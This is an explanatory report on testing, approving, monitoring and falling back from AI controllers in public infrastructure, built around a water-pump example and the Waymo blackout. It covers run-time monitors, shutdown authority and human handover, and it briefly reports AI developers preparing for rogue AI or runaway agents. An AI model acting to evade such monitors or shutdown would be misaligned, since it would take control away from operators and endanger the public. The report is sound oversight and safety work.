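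The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises the handbook's two groups of "loss scenarios". In the first, the controller issues an unsafe command. The AI might leave the pumps off during a burst because a level sensor has stuck, because its training data contained no bursts, or because its developer gave too much weight to the electricity bill. In the second, the command is safe but isn't carried out properly, perhaps because a crew left the pump in manual mode. Each scenario should lead to a requirement and a test. For the stuck sensor, the company might fit a second sensor, then freeze the first one's reading in a simulation to see what the AI does.

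STPA is harder to apply to a controller that has learned its behaviour. Senczyszyn and colleagues explain that the method assumes analysts can pick out individual control actions and their contexts, whereas a neural network spreads its decision-making across all its parameters. They studied reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They divide the task into phases and disturb each one systematically. For a simulated delivery drone, the phases were navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and the proposed disturbances included sensor noise, delayed responses and wind of up to 40 mph. The range of conditions in which the controller has behaved safely can then become its operating limits. For the pump AI, the phases might be the night refill, the morning peak and a burst main. Their approach provides no formal guarantees, and people still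 have to interpret the results by hand.

Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google estimated that doing the analysis earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight. Five months of part-time work by two engineers is a lot for a small water company, but two pumps are much simpler than Google's services, and Mylius notes that analysts can start with the worst losses and stop there.

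### Testing in stages

CISA recommends testing first on infrastructure built for testing, where crude simulations are useful because staff can repeat them quickly. As the system matures, staff can move to more realistic systems that still don't serve the public, including "hardware in the loop" setups, which connect real equipment to a simulated process. The AI should enter production for further testing only after enough testing on these systems.

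The water company could first run the model on a simulation of its pipes, using last year's demand, and then connect a real pump controller to the simulation. The second test might show that the controller responds too slowly or can't read the model's messages, which a software-only test would miss.

After these tests and before live use, the AI can run in shadow mode, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs. The old rule keeps running the pumps while engineers compare its decisions with the AI's. This is safe and fairly cheap, but it can hide mistakes that build up over several hours. For example, the AI's overnight schedule might have left the tanks a third full at 6 am, but engineers wouldn't see this because the old rule had filled the tanks and the AI started each hour from those levels. Engineers therefore also have to simulate the tank levels that the AI's own schedules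 would have produced.

A staged rollout follows shadow mode. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment*, guidance from October 2024, divides software releases into six phases. Hogan Lovells' *Security snippets* lists them as planning, development and testing, internal rollout, canary testing (giving a few users early access and watching closely), controlled rollout, and feedback, including from near misses. The guidance is mainly for software makers, but the same approach can be applied here. The company might let the AI run one pump on weekdays with staff watching, then both pumps, then nights. It should write down beforehand what would make it stop. The one-pump trial isn't fully isolated, though, because both pumps feed the same mains.

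The vendor may offer benchmark scores in place of some of these checks. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a benchmark very similar to the pump case, in which a learned controller runs the pumps of a simulated town. The controller kept the network more resilient than several simple alternatives did, including the usual tank-level rules, and its performance varied little. This is a good reason to try learned controllers, but it is weak evidence of how one would perform with this company's own tanks, pipes and demand. The alternatives also didn't include a robust planning method like the one for Randers.

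A control method's results can change with conditions, even within a single town. Besides the robust method, Ürkmez and colleagues tested one that kept a fixed safety margin from the tank limits. Under normal disturbances, the fixed-margin method never broke the limits and cost less than the robust method, at €407.9 a day. Under the most extreme disturbances, it broke them 2,088 times, while the robust method still had no violations. If results for the same pumps depend this much on conditions, a general score for an AI model, such as how well it answers engineering questions, is very weak evidence that the model can run a particular plant.

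### How much can clean tests prove?

Suppose the AI produces n schedules in testing and none of them is unsafe. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

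| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10 hours |
| 100 | about 3% | about 4 days |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 6 weeks |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 3.4 years |

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when software agents should be allowed to act without approval. Ten runs without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of one in four.

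In the last row, an AI that sets 8,760 schedules a year and fails once in 10,000 would still produce nearly one unsafe schedule a year. So after 3.4 years of testing without a failure, the company could say only that the AI would probably produce no more than about one unsafe schedule a year.

Real trials are also not independent. Most hours resemble the hour before, and 3.4 years may contain three serious heatwaves, which is closer to three trials of a heatwave than to 30,000. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* adds that trials under human review don't measure the failure rate without review, which is the rate the operator needs to know. If staff corrected a few schedules during the trial without reporting it, the clean record is partly due to their corrections.

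Testing is much faster in simulation. The robust controller for Randers took about 4 seconds to make each hourly decision on an ordinary processor, so it could make 30,000 decisions in a day and a half. But the bound then applies only to the simulated town. If the simulation leaves out bursts or closed valves, it can't show how the controller would handle them, however many runs are clean. Engineers can also deliberately choose the worst conditions, which finds failures much faster but doesn't give an average failure rate.

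*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing. As tests proceed, the method updates an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen before. Testers can stop once the bound falls below a threshold set in advance, with a small, known chance that they have stopped too early. That seems better than stopping on the planned launch date. But in its simplest form the method assumes that test inputs are independent draws from the same source, so it doesn't cover a town whose demand later changes.

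Some failures are too rare to detect reliably with any feasible amount of testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on testing AI models for harmful behaviour, shows that for a given testing budget there is a failure rate below which finding no failures isn't informative. The argument for safety then has to rest on something other than more tests.

### When most alarms are false

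Suppose the vendor's product also monitors the pumps for faults. It catches 99% of real faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings, and 1 in every 10,000 readings has a fault. A million readings will include 100 with faults, and the product will flag 99 of these. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy readings. Only about 1 in 100 of its 10,098 alarms will be real.

As with the generators, accuracy is a misleading measure here. This detector is right 99% of the time, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

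Reviewers should check how many alarms staff will get each day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates this for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 1% produces about 29 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1% produces about three. At the lower rate, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real in the pump case, assuming the detector still caught 99% of faults. Staff could probably handle three false alarms a day, but with 29 they would soon get used to dismissing alarms.

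Computer security teams have had this problem for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Not all the rest were errors, since about 27% were failed attacks and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate reason. A pump detector would likewise raise an alarm whenever a crew stopped a pump on purpose. Shadow mode is a good time to count these alarms, since nobody has to act on them yet.

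### Sign-off and the safety case

Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. CISA wants senior leaders, engineering and AI experts, and cybersecurity staff all involved in governing AI. The final approval should come from a person who can refuse it without missing a savings target or launch date of their own. A small company with no such person could hire an outside engineer or borrow one from a neighbouring utility.

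Besides test results, that person needs a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones that the evidence can support. For the pumps, the main claim might be that on days when the town uses up to 20,000 cubic metres, the AI can schedule both pumps without hourly approval and leave the tanks less than half full no more than once in 10,000 hours. The smaller claims would include that the hazard analysis was thorough, that the limits work, and that staff would notice a failure in time.

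A safety case can also support a claim that testing alone can't. Suppose tests show that the AI proposes an unsafe schedule at most once in 100 hours, and that the local controller fails to block an unsafe schedule at most once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, an unsafe schedule gets through at most about once in 10,000 hours. Each test needs only about 300 trials without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed to test both systems together. (If each bound has 95% confidence, the confidence in the combined claim could be as low as 90%.) Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see that it depends heavily on the failures being unrelated, and challenge that assumption. For example, the claim fails if both systems read the same level sensor, because one bad reading could affect both.

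Mylius argues that a safety case can't give high assurance unless it is based on a systematic hazard analysis, because otherwise nobody can be confident that it covers all the significant risks. A team can also write a persuasive case for a decision it has already made. The reviewer should spend some time looking for hazards the team left out, as well as checking the ones it included. A legal conformity assessment, where one applies, doesn't replace this review.

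### Trying the rollback

Before launch, the company should switch the AI on and then practise rolling back to the last version known to work, which for the first launch is the old tank-level rule. CISA asks operators to keep a known good state that they can restore from a backup. A backup that nobody has restored may be missing a password or rely on a data format that the new system has changed.

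The company needs to time the trial and compare the result with how fast the tanks empty. Say they normally stand 80 cm above the half-full mark and fall 20 cm an hour with the pumps off. Staff then have four hours to notice the problem, decide to act and restore the old rule. If the rollback takes 30 minutes, that is comfortable. If only the vendor can do it and the vendor's office opens on Monday, the company shouldn't launch. Staff should also try it with the tanks already low, because restoring the software doesn't refill them. (Designing and rehearsing the fallback is a matter for the contingency plan.)

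### When does an update need a new review?

CISA (2024) asks software makers to put all code and configuration changes through defined phases of testing. Changes to an AI model need at least as much care, because test results apply only to the version tested. If the vendor replaces the model every month, no version will run for more than about 720 hours without a failure, only enough to rule out failure rates above about one per 240 hours. Most of the assurance then has to come from parts that don't change, such as the limits in the local controller.

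Repeating the whole review every month would be impractical, and a company that tried would probably start skipping it. It could decide in advance how much to repeat:

| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| New screen layout | A check that the model and its limits are the same as before |
| Same model, retrained on newer data | Simulations, hardware tests, a period in shadow mode and sign-off |
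| New type of model, new data source, more authority or a new host | The whole review, starting with the inventory |
| No change to the AI, but a new housing estate, a new pump or forecast errors above a set limit | Hazard analysis, limits and tests for the new conditions |

The last row is the easiest to miss because no update prompts it. Someone has to be responsible for noticing when the town has grown or the forecasts have got worse.

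Any such rule makes urgent security fixes awkward, because the company must either run an untested version or leave a known vulnerability open while it tests the fix. A fairly good solution for the pumps is to go back to the tank-level rule, disconnect the AI and test the fix for a week or two. If the old rule still works, this only raises the electricity bill slightly.

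## What should a contingency plan for AI failure contain?

Even after a water company's pump AI passes review and goes live, it will probably fail sooner or later in a way the reviewers missed, so staff will need a plan. CISA's fairly brief guidance on this tells operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and to work out how to bypass or replace the AI.

A complete plan has seven parts: triggers for leaving AI control, a named person who can switch the AI off, a fallback, a reduced service for when the company can't supply everyone, preserved logs, a list of contacts, and conditions for switching the AI back on.

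### Triggers, and the person who acts on them

Staff should be able to read a trigger off a screen. "If the AI behaves strangely" is a poor trigger because two tired people at 3 am can disagree about what counts as strange. For the pumps, the triggers might be a tank close to the half-full mark, no new schedule for 70 minutes, or a demand forecast that has been more than 20% wrong for three hours. The first catches any failure that empties a tank, and the others give earlier warning of particular failures.

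In CISA's example of a maintenance AI, operators watch for unusual outputs with statistical process control, which compares each new value with the normal spread. A common version raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the values follow a bell curve, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time, or about 24 times a year for an AI that sets a schedule every hour. Hourly values aren't quite independent, but if they were, waiting for two unusual values in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 16 years. Waiting also delays detection by an hour, which is acceptable for a tank that holds a day's water but too long for one that holds 90 minutes' worth.

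Somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the AI off without asking permission, and the rota should name that person and a deputy. Thapa and colleagues list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator among the factors that weaken the response in their power-grid example.

How sure should this person be that something is wrong? If switching off costs C, and leaving a faulty AI on costs H, it is worth switching off whenever the chance of a fault is above C/H. Say a day on the old tank-level rule adds €50 to the electricity bill, and an empty tank would cost €500,000. Then the threshold is 1 in 10,000, so staff should switch off on the slightest suspicion. If switching off would itself cost €100,000, as it might for an AI that helps balance a power grid, the threshold rises to 20%, and a few minutes of checking are worthwhile. (These costs are invented.)

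### A simple controller that takes over

Some AI acts too fast for anyone to switch it off in time. Run-time assurance deals with this by having a second system watch the AI and take control from it automatically. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
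- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified
- a monitor that hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the system safe

Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the monitor but not the AI itself, so this approach suits a company that can't inspect its vendor's model.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits until a tank is half empty, it is too late, because the level keeps falling while the pumps start. The switching level has to be:

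lowest safe level + fastest fall × (time between checks + time to take over)

Suppose firefighters can drain a tank by 60 cm an hour, the monitor checks every 10 minutes, and the pumps need up to 15 minutes to start and catch up with demand. The monitor must then switch at 25 cm above the half-full mark. The tanks normally stand 80 cm above it, so the AI has 55 cm to work with. If the monitor checks every minute instead, it can switch at 16 cm, which leaves the AI 64 cm. (All this assumes that the pumps can keep up with the fire at all.)

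After a switch, the simple controller should stay in charge until a person hands control back. Otherwise the two controllers could swap every few minutes and wear out the pumps.

Run-time assurance only protects against dangers that the monitor can measure. A monitor that measures tank levels won't detect that the water has stood for weeks and lost its disinfectant. Run-time assurance also needs a simple controller good enough to run the service. For the pumps, the tank-level rule can fill that role, since it ran them for years. But nobody has a simple, verified rule for sorting a hospital's emergency patients, so if an AI does that job, the fallback has to be people.

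### When switching off is dangerous

Stopping a pump suddenly can send a pressure surge through the mains and burst a pipe, so even the pump AI needs a gradual shutdown. Elsewhere, stopping can be worse than carrying on for a while. For example, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions when many stopped during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

Handing control to staff can also be dangerous if the AI was running the system closer to its limits than people can manage. Suppose an AI lets a power line carry 95% of its rated load because it can react to a fault within a second. Staff who need ten minutes to react can't safely take over at 95%. The simple controller has to reduce the load first, perhaps to 80%, because the AI may be the faulty part.

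Staff also need to know the state of the system they are taking over. Thapa and colleagues include "unsafe handoffs" among the ways people lose effective control of an AI system. Whoever takes over the pumps needs to see which ones are running, which valves are shut and whether any of the AI's commands are still waiting to run.

The plan should therefore define more than one level of AI shutdown. Staff might first block new commands and keep the last safe settings, then hand over to the simple controller, and only then disconnect the AI completely. If they suspect tampering, they should disconnect it as soon as the simple controller has control.

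### Is there enough time?

The company also has a small tank on high ground that supplies a hospital and the streets around it. It holds 90 minutes of water at normal demand, and one pump fills it. If the AI wrongly stops that pump, the plan allows 20 minutes for staff to notice, 15 for the duty manager to decide to abandon the AI, 45 for a crew to drive to the pump house, and 20 for them to restart the pump by hand.

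That adds up to 100 minutes, so the tank runs dry ten minutes before the pump restarts. Each step looks reasonable alone, and people can easily approve such a plan without adding up the times. Thapa and colleagues make the time from detection to containment one of their five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure. The plan must also count the time before detection, because the tank is already draining.

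| Change to the plan | Time needed | Time available | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 min | 90 min | −10 min |
| A flow alarm cuts detection to 5 minutes | 85 min | 90 min | 5 min |
| The crew leaves when staff notice the problem, while the manager decides | 85 min | 90 min | 5 min |
| Both of these | 70 min | 90 min | 20 min |
| The control room can restart the pump remotely in 5 minutes | 40 min | 90 min | 50 min |
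| Large users cut total demand by a quarter once the manager decides | 100 min | 108 min | 8 min |

Sending the crew early is probably the fix with the smallest downside, since it only leads to some wasted journeys. Remote restart gains the most time, but it depends on a network that may have failed along with the AI.

A margin of five minutes isn't enough, because the crew will sometimes hit traffic. If the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, a plan that averages 85 minutes will overrun about a third of the time, compared with about 5% for one that averages 70.

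The figures in the table also depend on the tank being full when the pump stops. An AI that pumps mainly when electricity is cheap will sometimes leave it half full, with only 45 minutes of water. In that case, remote restart is the only change in the table that works, with five minutes to spare. It may be better not to let the AI control this tank.

A reduced service can protect the hospital even if the company makes none of these changes. The crew arrives after 80 minutes, when the tank has ten minutes of water left. If the crew first spends five minutes closing the valves to the streets, the tank will still hold enough for five minutes of normal service. The hospital normally uses a fifth of the water, so this will last it 25 minutes, and the pump will be running again after 20.

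The streets still lose their water, and dirt can get into pipes that have lost pressure, so the company may have to flush and test them afterwards. It should agree the order of priority with the hospital and other important users beforehand, and check that the valves work. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* quotes Todd Thiemann, of the research firm Omdia, on a similar idea, the "minimum viable company", which is the set of assets and services that a company must restore first to keep operating. For the hospital's water, that set might be one pump, a valve map and a working radio.

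### Logs and contacts

CISA wants operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to log its actions under an identity distinct from those of staff and ordinary machines. The plan should assign someone to copy these logs before rolling the AI back, because restoring an old version may overwrite them. The operator should keep the copy where it can access it without the vendor's help.

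Staff may need the logs within minutes, well before investigators do. Johnny Yu, of the research firm IDC, points out in the ITPro article that AI agents can make unintended changes quickly and on a large scale. Staff then have to undo these changes without undoing legitimate ones from the same period. For example, if an agent changed 200 pump settings overnight while an engineer changed three to deal with a burst main, staff would have to find the engineer's three changes and keep them.

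The contact list should have a vendor phone number that somebody answers at night. It also needs the regulator, the health authority, the hospital and neighbouring water companies, with a note of which neighbours use the same AI product, since they may soon have the same failure. The company should keep a paper copy in case the list is stored on the system that has failed.

### Why manual fallback gets worse with time

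Everyone in the control room may know how to run the pumps without the AI when it goes live, but five years later some of them may have left and the others may be out of practice.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When automation takes over routine work, people lose the skills that the work maintained. They still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work did, and they need time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their staff rarely have to intervene.

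Researchers have since measured some of these losses. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the drop may have had another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload.

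Neither study is about water pumps, but the pilots' results suggest that the company should worry more about whether staff will notice that a pump needs restarting than about whether they can restart it. So a drill should begin with a fault that staff have to find, such as a sensor that sticks while the AI's screen looks normal. The company should also run some drills at night, without warning and with the AI actually switched off, and time every step. If the crew is already waiting at the pump house when a drill starts, the drill tests only the last 20 minutes of the 100-minute plan.

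Occasional drills don't give each person much practice. With 12 people in the control room and two drills a year for two people each, everyone gets one turn every three years. If the company instead ran the pumps without the AI for one shift a week, with two people on duty, each person would get about nine shifts a year, and the pumps would use only a little extra electricity. CISA makes the related point that keeping people involved in decisions maintains the training they will need in an emergency. A grid company, however, can't safely turn off a fast automatic controller every week for practice, so its staff would have to use a simulator.

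### When everyone has the same supplier

Plans often rely on help from neighbours, who might lend engineers, pumps or tankers. This works well if the neighbours' systems fail at different times.

Suppose ten water companies each have a 1% chance of losing their AI on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten AIs fail together is 0.01^10, or 1 in 100 billion billion. When one fails, there is a 91% chance that the other nine are all working. If all ten companies instead rely on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that they all lose their AI together, and whenever one needs help, the other nine need it too. Each company's own risk is still 1%, so no company could detect the difference from its own records alone.

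Real cases are usually in between. If half of each company's 1% comes from the shared supplier and half from its own faults, then about half the time that one company fails, all its neighbours have failed too. So the company should ask which suppliers its neighbours depend on, and arrange some help that doesn't depend on those suppliers, such as a contract with a tanker firm.

A second AI supplier is the obvious remedy, but it can fail at the same time as the first. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (which some reports still call xAI) all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, US time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

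| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | about 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI), first record | 14:43 | 15:17 (fix made) | A routing error |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI), second record | 14:58 | 16:55 | None given |

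Anthropic's times come from a copy of its status record in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives OpenAI's second record with times, apparently in UTC, and OpenAI's status page confirms that the company resolved the problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the routing error and Anthropic's stated cause. Grok's times come from its status page, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

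eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* calculates that all three services were in trouble together for 93 minutes. That matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Anthropic's outage. If OpenAI's first fix solved most of its problem, the serious overlap was only 34 minutes. The status records also describe raised error rates for OpenAI and Anthropic, so some requests to those two probably still worked.

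Nobody has confirmed a common cause. A shared cause is plausible for Claude and Grok, because they began having problems within four minutes of each other and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners". But the timing could be a coincidence, and Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure issue. An operator that uses AI from two developers can't easily tell whether both rent computers in the same building.

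The problem also affected downstream companies. Pingoru (2026) reproduces a status record from Cursor, a coding tool, that shows a disruption of 2 hours 14 minutes, which Cursor blamed on Anthropic. These records don't show whether any power, water or hospital service was affected.

An operator has to prepare for switching to a second supplier, even when that supplier is working. eWeek notes that software built for one vendor's model needs instructions for changing to another, and Yu doubts that logins or a half-finished conversation can be transferred. ITPro lists two other fallbacks, reduced functions and a manual process, and recommends testing whichever one a company chooses. For the pumps, the tank-level rule is a better fallback than a second AI because it doesn't need a supplier.

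### Switching the AI back on

An operator is under some pressure to bring the AI back quickly, since it is losing the savings from the AI and its staff are doing extra work. But a service that is available again may not be stable yet. OpenAI (2026) reports that a network maintenance failure at one of its infrastructure providers disrupted its services on 23 July 2026. The services first recovered after about three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods caused a second wave of disruption, and full recovery took another 3 hours 10 minutes. An operator that had gone back to the AI at the first sign of recovery might have had to switch it off again.

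The plan should therefore set a waiting period, perhaps a full day for the pumps, and use it to check the AI. Yu recommends examining an AI system's outputs after any recovery. The company could test the AI on a few past days with known good schedules, then run it in shadow mode until the waiting period ends. It should also confirm that the version now running has passed its review, since the vendor may have changed the model to fix the fault.

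After an attack, the newest backup may be corrupted too, as Thiemann warns, so staff may have to restore one made before the tampering began.

Sometimes nobody will find the cause of a failure. CISA lists longer recovery among the effects of AI whose decisions people can't explain. If the cause is unknown, the company shouldn't restore the AI's full authority just because the fault hasn't recurred. It could let the AI propose schedules for staff to approve, or leave it off. The person who approved the launch should make this decision.

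### What developers and governments rehearse

In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in Axios that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers were also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

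Curi's original report on the AI companies' disaster planning is mostly about politics. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. The report also mentions runaway agents and criminals who misuse AI. Many unnamed industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, but their forecast is hard to check until then. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* instead describes the companies as preparing for a rogue AI that wreaks havoc on infrastructure.

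In 2024, CISA also held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other businesses, in which participants talked through their response to an imagined AI security incident. The exercises contributed to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to sharing information about such incidents that CISA's guidance recommends to operators. Sharing information would help a water company warn its neighbours, but the company can't find out from a tabletop exercise whether its crew can reach the pump house in 45 minutes.

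Curi doesn't report any plan by the developers to keep their customers' services running. If computing capacity were short after a disaster, a developer would have to choose which customers to reconnect first. An operator that depends on the developer's model, such as a hospital, should ask about that order before it signs a contract, and assume that it has no priority unless the contract gives it one.

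## What was missing when AI-dependent services failed?

Probably the best-documented failure of an AI-dependent public service happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis got stuck in the streets during a power cut. A state regulator questioned the company about it, and the city compiled its own emergency records.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request help from a remote assistance team in uncertain situations. The person who answers gives advice and doesn't take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo designed the cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also requests confirmation that it is safe to go and waits until somebody answers.

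That day, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the company's passenger service, with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble for several hours |
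| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, answers slow down, and some cars stay at dark junctions |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car. Staff call Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
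| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew. They are still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing doesn't include the patient's outcome. Stuck cars also blocked public transport in at least seven places and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, thinks this is an undercount because staff were too busy to write everything down. It also admits that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout.

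Waymo logged 1,593 robotaxi stops of at least two minutes during the December power outage in San Francisco, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly describes them as stoppages. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That figure is too high, because only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA seems to have counted stops as cars. Nobody has published the number of different cars that stopped, but "hundreds" is plausible. Some of the 1,593 stops were also ordinary, such as a car waiting to merge into heavy traffic.

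In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. That leaves at most 64 stops, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand.

### How a backlog forms

A company can estimate how many remote staff it needs with a simple formula:

staff kept busy = cars × minutes per answer / minutes between requests from each car

Suppose there are 800 cars, each car sends one request every 200 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is four requests a minute, which keeps two people busy. If a blackout makes each car send a request every 10 minutes, the team gets 80 requests a minute, enough to keep 40 people busy. (These numbers are invented. Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.)

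Say the company has ten people on duty, five times as many as it normally needs. They can answer 20 requests a minute. A car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving, because 200 cars send 20 requests a minute. The other 600 are standing still, for about half an hour each.

| Staff on duty | Requests answered per minute | Cars standing still | Average wait |
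|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 76 | 38 | 30 seconds |

Doubling the staff from 10 to 20 still leaves half the fleet stopped in the road. The jam also builds quickly. With 10 staff, about 600 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) cars are waiting after t minutes, or about 380 after 10 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the requests began to surge.

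Cutting requests is much cheaper than hiring more people. If the cars sent a tenth as many requests in a blackout, four people could keep up. The real problem is probably somewhat worse than in this model, because a car that stops at a junction holds up the cars behind it, some of which may then send requests too.

### What Waymo hadn't prepared for

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge for its fleet. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Both may be partly right, since blackouts are common but Waymo had never had so many cars in one that large.

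Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. The company was now changing them "to match our current scale". So the fleet had outgrown a safety procedure, and apparently nobody had tested whether the procedure would still work with hundreds of cars in a large blackout. A rough calculation like the one above would have been enough to raise the question.

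Each car did roughly what its designers intended. One car can reasonably wait at a junction where the traffic lights are out until somebody confirms that it can go, but hundreds of cars doing so block traffic across the city. This was a common-mode failure, because the blackout made all the cars need the same remote assistance at once.

Waymo also had no early signal to start clearing the streets. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and with that alert it could have started at 5 pm.

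Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the city needed for reporting stuck cars, failed as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests that had left its cars stuck.

Waymo had already had a warning during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. In December, the mayor again had to contact Waymo himself. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, he called its chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately.

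In its filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests, though some outside experts had first suspected that the cars lost their mobile phone connection. A larger disaster could easily cut that connection, and then extra remote staff wouldn't help. Cummings argued in Reuters' *Blackout exposes robotaxi emergency gaps* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

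### Did the changes work?

Waymo says it has given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there can cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation.

This last change directly addresses the backlog, but it also removes a safety check. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, which is encouraging, but the company didn't say how many of those crossings followed a confirmation. We therefore can't infer much from them about how safely the cars cross without one.

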